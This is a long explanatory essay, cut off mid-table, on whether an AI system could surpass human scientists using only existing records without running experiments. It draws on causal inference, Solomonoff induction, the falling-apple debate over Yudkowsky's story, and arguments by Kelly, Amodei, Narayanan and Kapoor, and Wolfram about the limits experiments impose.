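# Whether superhuman understanding requires experimentation and acting in the world

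## What the question asks

Scientists learn about the world partly by recording what happens when they leave it alone, and partly by running experiments, in which they change something and record what follows. AI systems learn much of what they know from records that people made. Could such a system understand the world better than any human scientist without running its own experiments? Research in causal inference, learning theory and psychology is relevant to the question. AI safety researchers care about the answer because many hope that a machine that only studies and answers questions would be easier to control than one that acts.

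Suppose someone gives an AI system every scientific record that exists today, including journals, laboratory notebooks, telescope archives, genome databases and unpublished drug trials. The system has ample time and computing power but no laboratory. It is an *oracle*, an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action in the world. The records are its *given data*, a fixed body of data that it had no part in choosing. What could it come to understand?

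An oracle that could only read existing records could surely learn a good deal from them. No person has read more than a small fraction of those records, and the oracle could connect a forgotten toxicology report with a recent protein structure, or notice that two fields have measured the same constant and disagree. But the records may not settle some questions, such as whether a drug that nobody has ever taken damages the liver after ten years of use. Chemistry and the histories of similar drugs might determine the answer, but if two answers fit every record equally well, further reading will not help.

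### Two senses of "superhuman"

The drug question shows that "superhuman understanding" covers two achievements. One is to draw more from the existing evidence than people have drawn. Johannes Kepler discovered that the planets' orbits are elliptical from observations Tycho Brahe had already made, and a machine that had discovered this from the same observations before Kepler would have been superhuman in this sense. The other is to answer questions that the existing evidence can't settle. A better reader makes progress where people have misread the evidence, but if the evidence leaves two answers open, that reader can only recognize this and perhaps name the measurement that would decide between them.

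A problem may be open because nobody has found the answer in the existing records, or because the records don't contain it. The two cases look alike from the outside, which limits what any argument can prove. A discovery that an AI system makes in old data is evidence that the records hold structure nobody had noticed, but it doesn't bear on questions the records can't answer. A proof that some questions need an experiment doesn't show how many of the interesting ones do. Which questions the records can answer also depends on theory, because someone with a well-confirmed theory can rule out more from the same records than someone without one.

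### Predicting and understanding

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle whose predictions are correct for every particle physics experiment, chemical reaction and protein. They argue that it would transform science, but that scientists would still want to understand how the predictions come about. They take their standard for understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that people can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. In their account, a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not meet this standard. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* that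 it predicts with superhuman accuracy but cannot directly contribute to the theory of how proteins fold.

The philosopher James Woodward has a different test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. He holds that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Coulomb's law passes because it gives the electric field around a long straight charged wire and also the field if someone bends the wire into a loop or flattens it into a plane. The explanation leaves out the wire's colour because changing it wouldn't affect the field. This kind of test suits machines as well as people. The abilities that Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) propose to measure in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* include inferring how things would differ under other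 circumstances.

The two standards give different results for the imaginary oracle. By stipulation, it predicts every experiment, including the ones on bent wires, so it passes Woodward's test on any question an experiment could address. But it lacks a compact theory that someone could hold in mind, and more experiments would not supply one. Woodward's standard is therefore the useful one for asking whether understanding requires experiments, since a system might forecast an undisturbed world perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed it.

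Planetary motion provides a small, real example of a model predicting better than it understands. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. The team then trained it further on a small set of force vectors, which give the strength and direction of the sun's pull at each point of an orbit, but its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions, they got a different nonsensical law of gravity for each slice of the data. Nobody could use this collection of rules of thumb to go on from planets to tides and cannonballs, as one can with Newton's law.

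Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that a network can learn mechanics from watching orbits. They kept the same passive kind of data but changed the learner. The original transformer had split each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, with no built-in information about which bins were neighbours. Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from accumulating. They then varied how many past positions the network was given. With a long history it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, but with only the most recent positions it formed an internal representation of Newton's forces. The reason is that in Newtonian mechanics, over short time steps, a planet's next position depends only on its present position and the one just before.

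So the original failure came from the learner's design, and the records contained information it had not extracted. But Liu's team knew which law they were looking for when they shortened the network's view. Krenn and colleagues had already warned that rediscoveries prove little about new discovery, because the people who build a system may put the answer into its design without noticing.

### What "acting" can mean

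People who argue that an AI system must act in order to understand may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean *active data selection*, which means choosing what data to obtain next based on what one has learned. A program that schedules a telescope can do this without changing the stars it observes.

They may mean *intervention*, which is setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* says that a purely natural process, with nobody choosing anything, can qualify if it has the right causal history. Scientists call this a natural experiment. For example, a landslide that blocks salmon from one lake but not its neighbour is an intervention on the number of salmon, provided that whatever caused the landslide did not also affect the lake in some other way.

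Or they may mean *agency*, the degree to which a system has actions open to it and uses them in pursuit of goals (the AI safety nonprofit LawZero has built a research programme around doing without it). Acting freely is not enough to make an experiment. A doctor who gives a new drug to the sickest patients on the ward is pursuing a goal, but is not choosing patients in order to learn from them. Nor is the doctor intervening in the technical sense, because the severity of the illness still determines who gets the drug, so the ward's records may well make a good drug look deadly. In the encyclopedia's example, an experimenter watches the air pressure and freely sets a barometer's needle to match it. The needle's position still correlates with storms, even though moving the needle does not cause them.

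Selecting data, changing the world and pursuing a goal usually occur together in a working laboratory, and they also do in some AI systems. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe game-playing programs that receive an internal reward for taking actions whose consequences they cannot yet predict well. Such a program selects its data, changes the state of the game and pursues a goal with the same action. If it learns faster than a program that watches recordings, any of the three could be the reason, and finding out which requires an experiment that separates them.

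### Passive does not mean observational

*Passive learning* is learning from data that the learner did not select or cause. The data can be *observational*, recorded from a system running undisturbed, or *interventional*, recorded after someone intervened. A medical student who reads the report of a randomised trial, for example, learns passively from an experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the data in a paper remain interventional even for someone who only reads it. The oracle has no laboratory, but its records of the world include the results of millions of experiments.

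A system that learns only from records of others' experiments may learn how to experiment as well as what the experiments found. Lampinen's team trained an artificial agent purely by imitation, on recordings of an expert handling systems of five linked variables. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn to learn which ones influenced which, then used the findings to push one chosen variable as high as possible. In the recordings, variable D never influenced variable E. The researchers then tested the agent on new systems in which E depended mainly on D. It carried out the experiments, found that link, and earned close to the maximum reward.

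The agent had passively learned a method, but it still had to intervene to find the new link. In further tests, the same team confirmed that watching the new system was not enough. The systems were also tiny by the standards of real science. Still, the result rules out the simple argument that a passive learner can never get beyond correlations.

### Two models that observation cannot separate

A case small enough to work out in full is the easiest place to see what an intervention adds. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one for each variable, that show how the variable's direct causes and chance together produce its value. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the model's *causal graph*. The notation do(X=x) stands for an intervention that sets X to the value x. In the model, this means replacing the equation for X with X=x and leaving the other equations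 unchanged.

Let X and Y each be 0 or 1. In model A, X is a fair coin flip, and Y copies X with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the opposite value, so the arrow runs from X to Y. In model B the roles are swapped, so the arrow runs from Y to X. In model A, the probability that both are 1 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability that X is 1 and Y is 0 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The other two probabilities are calculated the same way, and model B gives the same four numbers.

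| | Model A (X causes Y) | Model B (Y causes X) |
|---|---|---|
| X=0, Y=0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| X=0, Y=1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| X=1, Y=0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| X=1, Y=1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of Y=1 on seeing X=1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of Y=1 under do(X=1) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of X=1 under do(Y=1) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Someone who watches the pair a million times will learn the four numbers very precisely but nothing about the direction of the arrow. Every possible run of observations is as probable under A as under B, so an observer who starts with even odds between them, however intelligent, will end with even odds.

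Now let someone force X to 1. In model A the equation for Y is still in place, and Y copies the new value with probability 0.8. In model B, Y never depended on X and remains a fair coin. Each time Y comes up 1, the odds on model A rise by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6; each time it comes up 0, they fall by a factor of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If A is true, 24 trials bring about 19 ones and 5 zeros on average, which puts the odds at roughly 100 to 1 in favour of A. If B is true, 21 trials bring the odds to roughly 100 to 1 the other way. (These are averages on a logarithmic scale, and luck matters at such small numbers: two fewer ones than expected in the 24 trials would cut the odds on A to about 6 to 1.)

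The problem with the coins also arises for variables that follow a bell curve. Eslami (2026), in *Interventional Score Geometry for Causal Inference*, gives an example in which Y is 0.8 times X plus random noise. A second model, in which X is about 0.49 times Y plus noise, gives exactly the same joint distribution. But raising X by one unit from outside raises the average of Y by 0.8 in the first model and doesn't change it in the second. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) shows how to reverse any linear pair of this kind. *Entropic Causality and Greedy Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2017) describes the field's task as finding assumptions about the equations or the noise under which observation can reveal the causal direction. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives the everyday example of the weather and a barometer's readings, which change together, and only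 tampering with one of them shows which drives the other.

Even the right experiment answers only the question it tests. Suppose neither X nor Y causes the other, and each instead copies a hidden third coin with probability of about 0.89. The joint table is again the same, and under do(X=1) the chance of Y=1 is 0.5, as in model B. To distinguish this model from model B, someone would have to force Y as well.

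An oracle that reads an honest report of the 24 trials reaches the same odds as the person who ran them, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on who does the forcing. Without such a report in its library, the oracle stays at even odds for ever, unless something else it knows about the two variables favours one answer.

Much of the disagreement is about how often science is in that last position. Some think existing records can be enough, because they contain so many experiments, and so much that nobody has noticed, that a good enough reader could surpass every human scientist. Others think experiments set the limits, since no amount of intelligence can extract an answer that the records don't determine. Another view is that a system learns faster or better when it chooses its own actions and sees what follows than when it receives its data from others. And some people accept that new experiments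 are necessary but deny that the AI system must run them, since it could propose experiments for others to carry out.

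## The view that given data can suffice

The boldest statement of this view is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of the dangers of advanced AI. It is set on an Earth where people as intelligent as Einstein are common. One night the stars start to flicker, with one star each second becoming either brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as a binary code. Within hours they find that the code falls into groups of 32 bits and nearly repeats every 512 groups, as the rows of a picture would. The flickering stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that.

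The physicists work out that the pictures show objects in a space of five dimensions. The second picture shows them that the objects move, and the third shows how the motion changes. By the fifth, they can predict almost exactly what will arrive. They have not experimented on the aliens' world, and nobody has told them how to send a signal back.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. A "Bayesian superintelligence", in his account, would shift its belief in each hypothesis exactly as far as the evidence warrants. He writes that such a mind, given a webcam, would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. He meant only that the theory would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps behind Newtonian mechanics, though readers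 sometimes remember him as claiming that the machine would deduce the laws of physics. He adds that the machine might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

It takes at least three frames to show acceleration. At 30 frames a second, a falling apple travels about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second.

Yudkowsky states a limit on what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, one new bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. This limit is generous, since twenty bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits. He adds that repeated information counts only once, and that a bit carries no information about anything with which it has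 zero correlation across all the worlds the observer considers possible. For this second reason, the record of the two coins carries no information about the direction of causation.

### Solomonoff induction

The theory behind the claim is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints the data. The predictor starts with every program that a chosen computer could run, and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far, and predicts the next symbol by combining the predictions of the remaining programs according to their weights.

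*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a man who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. The next number could be 4, or it could be 5 if the street uses only 1 and the primes. Solomonoff's method keeps both theories but favours ordinary counting, because a program that counts is shorter than one that tests for primes.

Some programs give probabilities instead of a fixed output, and evidence shifts weight between them gradually. Suppose one hypothesis takes 20 bits to write and a rival takes 30, so the shorter one starts out 1,024 times as probable. If the rival predicts every bit with certainty while the shorter one treats each as a coin flip, the two are equally probable after ten correct predictions. A more complicated theory has to make up for each extra bit of its length by predicting better.

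Solomonoff also proved how well the method works. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that really generates the data. At each step t, let Mₜ be the probability the predictor gives to the next bit being 1, and let pₜ be the true probability. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, explains that if one squares each gap between the two and adds up the squares, the expected total stays below a fixed limit, however long the data run:

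Expected value of Σ (Mₜ − pₜ)² ≤ (K ln 2) / 2

The formula holds up to a small constant that depends on technical details. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) gives it in the same form. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives K ln 2 instead of (K ln 2)/2 because it sums the errors for both symbols, 0 and 1.

The proof is short. The true program is one of the voters and starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so the vote gives the observed data at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true program does. A predictor's surprise at each new bit can be measured by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it had assigned to that bit. The vote's total surprise then exceeds the true program's by at most K bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that a limit of this kind holds for every possible sequence. When the vote and the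 true program assign different probabilities to the next bit, the vote's extra surprise is, on average, at least 2/ln 2 times the square of the difference. On average, therefore, these squares add up to at most K ln 2 / 2.

Suppose K is 1,000, about the length of a 125-character program. The limit is then 1,000 × 0.693 / 2, or about 347, over an endless stream. Each error of 0.5 would use up 0.25 of this, so on average the predictor could make an error that large fewer than 1,400 times. The predictor's typical error would be below two percentage points over the first million bits, and below a tenth of a point over the first billion. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that, given unlimited computing time, the method succeeds once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the program that produces it.

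This is the best theoretical support for the view that a strong enough mind needs little data. If the world runs on a short program, an ideal learner will soon predict it nearly perfectly from passive observation alone.

### What the bound leaves out

K measures the program for the whole stream, and a program that prints webcam footage needs much more than the laws of physics. It also has to specify an apple, a light source, a lens, and how the camera turns light into numbers. The limit looks very different when K includes all this. The table applies the limit to one frame of 7.4 million bits.

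| Shortest program for the stream (K) | Limit on total squared error | Limit on typical error per bit in the first frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 347 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 1 million bits | about 347,000 | 22 percentage points |
| 10 million bits | about 3.5 million | 69 percentage points |

Someone who always answered "50%" could never be off by more than 50 points, so with the longest program the theorem guarantees nothing about the first frame. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recommends the method for "long sequences of low complexity", and three frames of an apple are a short sequence of high complexity. More footage of the same scene would help, because the predictor has to learn what the apple looks like only once. But a change of subject brings new errors. Solomonoff describes a system that has answered many questions about algebra and is suddenly asked about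 linguistics. Its errors will not stay small, because a program that can answer both kinds of question is much longer than one that can answer only algebra questions.

K also depends on the programming language. For any string, someone could design a computer with that string built in, which would give the string a K of 1. The usual answer is that K differs between two reasonable languages by at most the length of a program that translates one into the other. A 2,000-bit translator would add about 693 to the limit, which is negligible over a long stream. But more data can correct a bad starting preference only if the competing theories predict different data. If Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same frames, the choice of language may determine which ranks higher, however many frames arrive.

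The method also faces the problem that no computer can carry it out, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. Approximations can't fully solve this problem, as Sterkenburg shows with a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor will never learn. At each step, the program computes the predictor's forecast and writes down a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. So every real machine will miss some patterns, though nobody has shown that the laws of nature are among them. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this undermines the usual defence. Supporters answer the problem of language by saying that different starting points converge in the end, and the problem of computability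 by pointing to approximations. But they can't give both answers, because no approximation that a computer can run has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal.

The theorem also assumes that some program generates the entire stream. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes a stream in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while an adversary chooses the odd-numbered bits by looking at the predictor's forecasts. Although the copying rule is simple, the predictor's confidence in it never converges to 100 percent. The paper proposes a modified predictor that does learn partial rules of this kind. Most scientific laws are also partial, in that they describe how an apple falls but don't predict who will drop it.

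The most important gap for the question of experiments is that the limit covers only the stream the predictor receives. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) studies a system that learns from records of one way of behaving and must then predict the results of another. Even if the system matches the ideal predictor perfectly on the records, its predictions for actions absent from them "remain unconstrained". If the new behaviour reaches some situation 50 times as often as the recorded behaviour did, the guarantee can be 50 times weaker, and if the records never include that situation, there is no guarantee.

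A Solomonoff predictor given data from the two coins would stay within its error limit whichever coin it treated as the cause. If one causal explanation took a shorter program than the other, the predictor could favor that one. People who trust that nature is simple may be content with this, and they will often be right. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the shorter explanation is true, because a wrong choice would never show up as an error in predicting the data.

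### What three frames record

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued against the webcam claim in a post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The post attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's words require. Titotal takes the claim to mean that the machine would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one picture of an apple and one of some grass. Titotal chose this interpretation because merely writing a theory down, which a monkey at a typewriter could do, isn't deducing it.

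The post assumes that the machine can decode the image file. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near the middle of a red patch shift further than marks near its edge. Some marks vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other, and nothing outside the patch changes. This is enough to suggest a projection of a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame lets the machine estimate acceleration, and a few more make it likely that the acceleration is constant. Further frames quickly become less informative, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing.

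None of this shows that masses attract each other. If anything, a video of two falling apples counts against it, because they fall side by side at the same rate without moving closer together. They do attract each other, but far too weakly to see. The force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. With nothing else acting, the attraction would move each apple a little over a nanometre in ten seconds. One webcam pixel would cover about a millimetre of the scene, several hundred thousand times that distance. (titotal gives an even smaller movement because of an arithmetic error, but the conclusion is the same.)

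Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two masses in the 1790s, an experiment that, according to the post, nobody performs by accident. He needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Several theories fit the frames at least as well as Newton's:

- The camera is on a spaceship that is accelerating steadily.
- The ground exerts a constant force on everything above it.
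- Objects have some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.
- Things simply accelerate downwards unless something stops them.

Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. A preference for simple theories counts against such an explanation. Even a machine that thought of attraction between masses could not tell how the attraction weakens with distance. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's pull changes by about three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law and about five parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law, and a webcam can't measure either change.

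General relativity is even harder to infer from a falling apple, because near the ground its predictions differ from those of Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion. Its early support came from a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century that Newton's theory could not explain, and from photographs of a solar eclipse that showed starlight bending by less than a thousandth of a degree.

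At the end of the post, titotal reveals that both pictures in it are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that concluded from those pixels that general relativity governed the scene would have been wrong.

### The replies

The post drew a long discussion, in which defenders of the webcam claim made two good points.

A real image of a falling apple contains much more information than the fall itself. The apple casts shadows, water droplets on its skin bend light, and its colours depend on how matter absorbs light. A machine might infer the laws of electromagnetism from these effects, and then relativity, which is roughly the order in which physicists discovered them. The apple's existence is also informative, since it requires chemistry and a long history of life, and few sets of physical laws would allow either. Even a computer-generated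 apple carries some information about the real world, because the person who made it had seen apples.

This widens the range of evidence considerably, but the camera still loses most of it. A webcam records three numbers for each pixel: the total light that passed through a red, a green and a blue filter. Those numbers don't preserve the dark lines in sunlight's spectrum that show which atoms absorbed the light, and no amount of thought can recover them. It also isn't obvious that a machine with no other knowledge could tell whether explaining an image of an apple requires chemistry or only a graphics program.

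The defenders also argue that physical laws are short programs. One of them put general relativity at a few thousand bits of Python, assuming unlimited computing power, whereas a few images hold megabytes of data. On this argument, very few programs that short would fit the images, so the true laws should stand out. Newton's theory may look simpler than Einstein's only because people find flat space natural. To a mind used to curved geometry, Einstein's equations might be about as short. Newton's theory is quicker to compute, but that doesn't matter here because Solomonoff's weights depend only on a program's length, not its running time.

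I'd accept the point about running time, but the rest of the argument has a gap.

The rule "everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate" fits the same frames and is a shorter program than either theory. The laws are also a small part of any program that prints the images, since most of the program describes the apple, the light and the camera. A program with the wrong laws can still be the shortest if those laws make the rest easier to describe.

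Much then depends on what "under consideration" means. A Solomonoff predictor gives every computable hypothesis some weight before it sees any data, including general relativity, so in the weakest sense the claim is true without any frames. For the frames to matter, they would have to raise general relativity above its rivals, and they can hardly do that against Newton's theory when the two predict the same pixels. The odds between them stay at their prior values, which favor the simpler theory. If general relativity takes 10 bits more to write, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against it, and if it takes 100 bits more, about 10³⁰ to 1.

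The frames do contain one hint. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the thought that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration, which is the spaceship theory from titotal's list. A mind that had already explored curved geometry might well go from there to Einstein's equations. So the claim holds if it means only that a superintelligence could think of general relativity after very little data. The webcam would still give it almost no reason to believe the theory.

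### A library in place of a webcam

titotal concedes that an AI could deduce the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same information. That concession leaves room for a more modest version of the view, in which the machine reads the scientific literature. Its given data then include Cavendish's measurement, the tables of Mercury's orbit and the eclipse photographs, along with the results of a great many other experiments. The objection that a webcam can't isolate one cause from another loses much of its force, because experimenters have already isolated many of them and written down what they found.

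In *That Alien Message*, the humans also rely on experiments that others have done. They infer much of the aliens' physics from pictures, but before they build anything in the aliens' world, they get onto its internet and read a handful of the aliens' physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had".

The history of general relativity suggests that published records can contain evidence for a theory long before anyone proposes it. Urbain Le Verrier reported an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit in 1859, and Einstein explained it with general relativity in 1915. By 1900 a reader could also have found Maxwell's equations, Michelson and Morley's failure to detect any effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light, and Eötvös's careful measurements showing that different materials fall at the same rate. No one can know whether a better reader would have reached the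 theory in 1900, but that reader would have had evidence, absent from the webcam footage, that favoured it over Newton's.

Solomonoff's theory supports the same conclusion. For a reader with a library, the relevant quantity is the length of the shortest program for the new data given the library's contents, which can be far smaller than K. Solomonoff notes that building prior knowledge into the reference computer shortens the programs and reduces the error. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, supplying all existing scientific knowledge also makes the choice of language matter less.

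Text is a less direct record of the world than webcam footage, because people wrote it. A system that learns to predict journal articles learns what scientists write, which includes mistakes and leaves out many failed experiments. To learn about the world, it has to treat each article as evidence that may be wrong and work out what might have led someone to write it. LawZero's proposed Scientist AI is meant to read this way, explaining what it reads without pursuing goals of its own.

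The modest version also depends on how many discoveries like Einstein's could still be made from published work alone, which can't be settled by mathematical proof. Researchers can get some idea by training models only on texts written before a known discovery and seeing how close they come to making it.

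## The view that experiments limit what can be understood

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks that no intelligence could figure out how the human body works by reading all the scientific literature and then contemplating it. He makes this argument in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that any problem can be solved by thinking about it cleverly enough. He was answering people who expected a smarter-than-human AI to cure cancer, heart disease and even death within a few years of its arrival. Kelly objects that nobody knows how cells age, that finding out will take a great many experiments, and that thinking faster doesn't make living things respond faster. He doesn't deny that such an AI could exist or that it would speed up science.

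Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects much more from AI than Kelly does, but he agrees that intelligence needs other things to work with. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it runs out of planes. Amodei suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that can limit these returns: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of some systems, human constraints such as the rules on clinical trials, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways round many of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell cultures that replace some animal experiments.

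In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. They emphasise limits outside the AI itself, since an AI that improved its own design would still need permission to test drugs or economic policies on people. They argue that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let such experiments multiply quickly. They therefore see "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition", though they don't claim that progress will stop.

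These writers mean different things when they say that experiments limit understanding. The data needed to answer a question may not exist, a simulation may be unable to replace the experiment, or the experiment may take a long time.

### Data that nobody has collected

Particle physicists have many theories about what lies beyond the known particles, but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Kelly goes further, writing that even physicists a thousand times smarter "will know nothing new" without a collider.

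This view is too strong, because reasoning can give scientists something to look for long before an experiment finds it. In 1964, physicists working with pen and paper proposed the particle now called the Higgs boson, 48 years before experiments at the Large Hadron Collider found it. But their theory didn't predict the particle's mass, and some rival theories had no such particle, so physicists needed a collider to show that it existed.

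According to Amodei, the problem with biological data is more its quality than its quantity. Biologists rarely have clean data that isolate one effect from thousands of others, or that come from an intervention. He once collected large sets of protein measurements that didn't record the cells' types or their stage of division. AI's successes so far are consistent with his view. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with strong data infrastructure, such as structural biology, rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

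Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to forecasting elections. They think trained teams of people already come close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains when a forecaster has made the best use of the available evidence. In their 2025 guide to the essay, they explain that better polls would reduce this error. But they doubt that a lot of computation would help the way it does in chess.

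The best reply is that better theorists need fewer experiments. Suppose 1,000 theories seem to fit everything known. A yes-or-no experiment is guaranteed to eliminate at most half of them, so a scientist may need ten experiments to get down to one. A better theorist might notice that 992 of the theories contradict some old measurement. Three experiments can decide between the remaining eight, but even the best theorist would need those experiments.

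Amodei thinks that biology could benefit greatly from better theorists. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a system found in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He suspects that scientists who were better at making connections could make hundreds of such discoveries. The example supports him only in part, because researchers also ran experiments during those 25 years. Experiments published in 2007 showed that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses, and others in 2012 showed that scientists could direct one of its proteins to cut a chosen stretch of DNA. A better theorist in 1990 might have guessed the first result, but someone would still have had to test it.

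Missing data therefore limit which new questions a machine can answer, but not how far it can surpass people at reading the existing records.

### What simulation can replace

A system that knows the laws of physics could try to calculate the result of an experiment instead of running it, but this does not always work. Physicists wrote down the equations that govern molecules in the 1920s, and chemists still need laboratories.

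An exact description of a quantum system quickly becomes too large to store as particles are added. A particle with two possible states, such as an electron whose spin points up or down, takes two numbers to describe, one for each state. Two particles take four numbers, because the pair can be up-up, up-down, down-up or down-down. Each further particle doubles the count, so 50 particles take 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Storing them at 16 bytes each would fill about 18 million gigabytes. An exact description of 300 particles takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Experimenters avoid this problem by putting the 300 particles together and measuring what they do.

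Chemists and physicists seldom need the exact description, though. The count grows so fast because of entanglement, which links particles so that nobody can fully describe one without the others. Fifty particles with no entanglement take only 100 numbers. In many materials near their lowest energy, entanglement links each particle mainly to its neighbours. If the particles sit in a row, physicists can give each one two tables of, say, 100 by 100 numbers and recover the state of the whole row by multiplying the tables. Fifty particles then take a million numbers instead of a million billion, and a row twice as long takes only twice as many. The method works badly when entanglement spreads along the row, as it often does after a sudden disturbance.

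Someone also has to find out whether an approximation is good enough. Kelly accepts that people will one day simulate a cell and run the simulation many times faster than a real cell. But they will have to test it against real cells, and those tests will run only at the speed of the real cells.

Chaos is a separate problem, which would remain even with unlimited computing power. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely gives only about ten more days of useful prediction, and measuring it a million times more precisely gives about 20. Amodei concludes that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict such systems only marginally further ahead than today's computers. This limits prediction, but it isn't much of an argument for experiments.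 A meteorologist who wants to know where a particular storm will be in two months can't find out in a laboratory either, and has to wait. Many of the general patterns that scientists care about also remain predictable despite chaos. Nobody can forecast London's weather on a given day five years from now, but July that year will almost certainly be warmer than January.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, which means that even someone who knows the rules and the starting point exactly cannot learn the outcome with much less work than following the process step by step. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour according to a simple rule about the cells nearby. The network then saw the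 first half of new patterns and had to continue them. It usually succeeded with simple patterns but got complicated ones only roughly right.

One network's failure doesn't show that no shortcut exists. Wolfram's general claim rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that natural systems, people and AIs all perform computations of at most equal sophistication. This is a conjecture that people can reasonably doubt. He also gives much of the reply himself when he writes that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that someone can predict with limited effort, and that AI could help find them. For example, nobody can track all the molecules in a gas, but its pressure follows from its temperature and density. Irreducibility doesn't make a laboratory necessary, either. A computer may have to go through every step, but it can sometimes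 take those steps much faster than nature does.

Some answers follow from known laws but would take more computation to calculate than anyone has. This limit, unlike missing data, restricts how much a machine can work out from what people already know. A machine could still become superhuman on such problems by finding approximations that people have missed.

### How long experiments take

Suppose that lab work fills 90% of a research cycle and thinking fills the other 10%. Infinitely fast thinking removes only the 10%. Each cycle then takes 0.9 times as long as before, so the laboratory completes 1/0.9, or about 1.11, cycles in the time that one used to take. That is a gain of 11%. The same calculation for other kinds of research gives very different results:

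| Share of the cycle spent on experiments | Speed-up if thinking is ten times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
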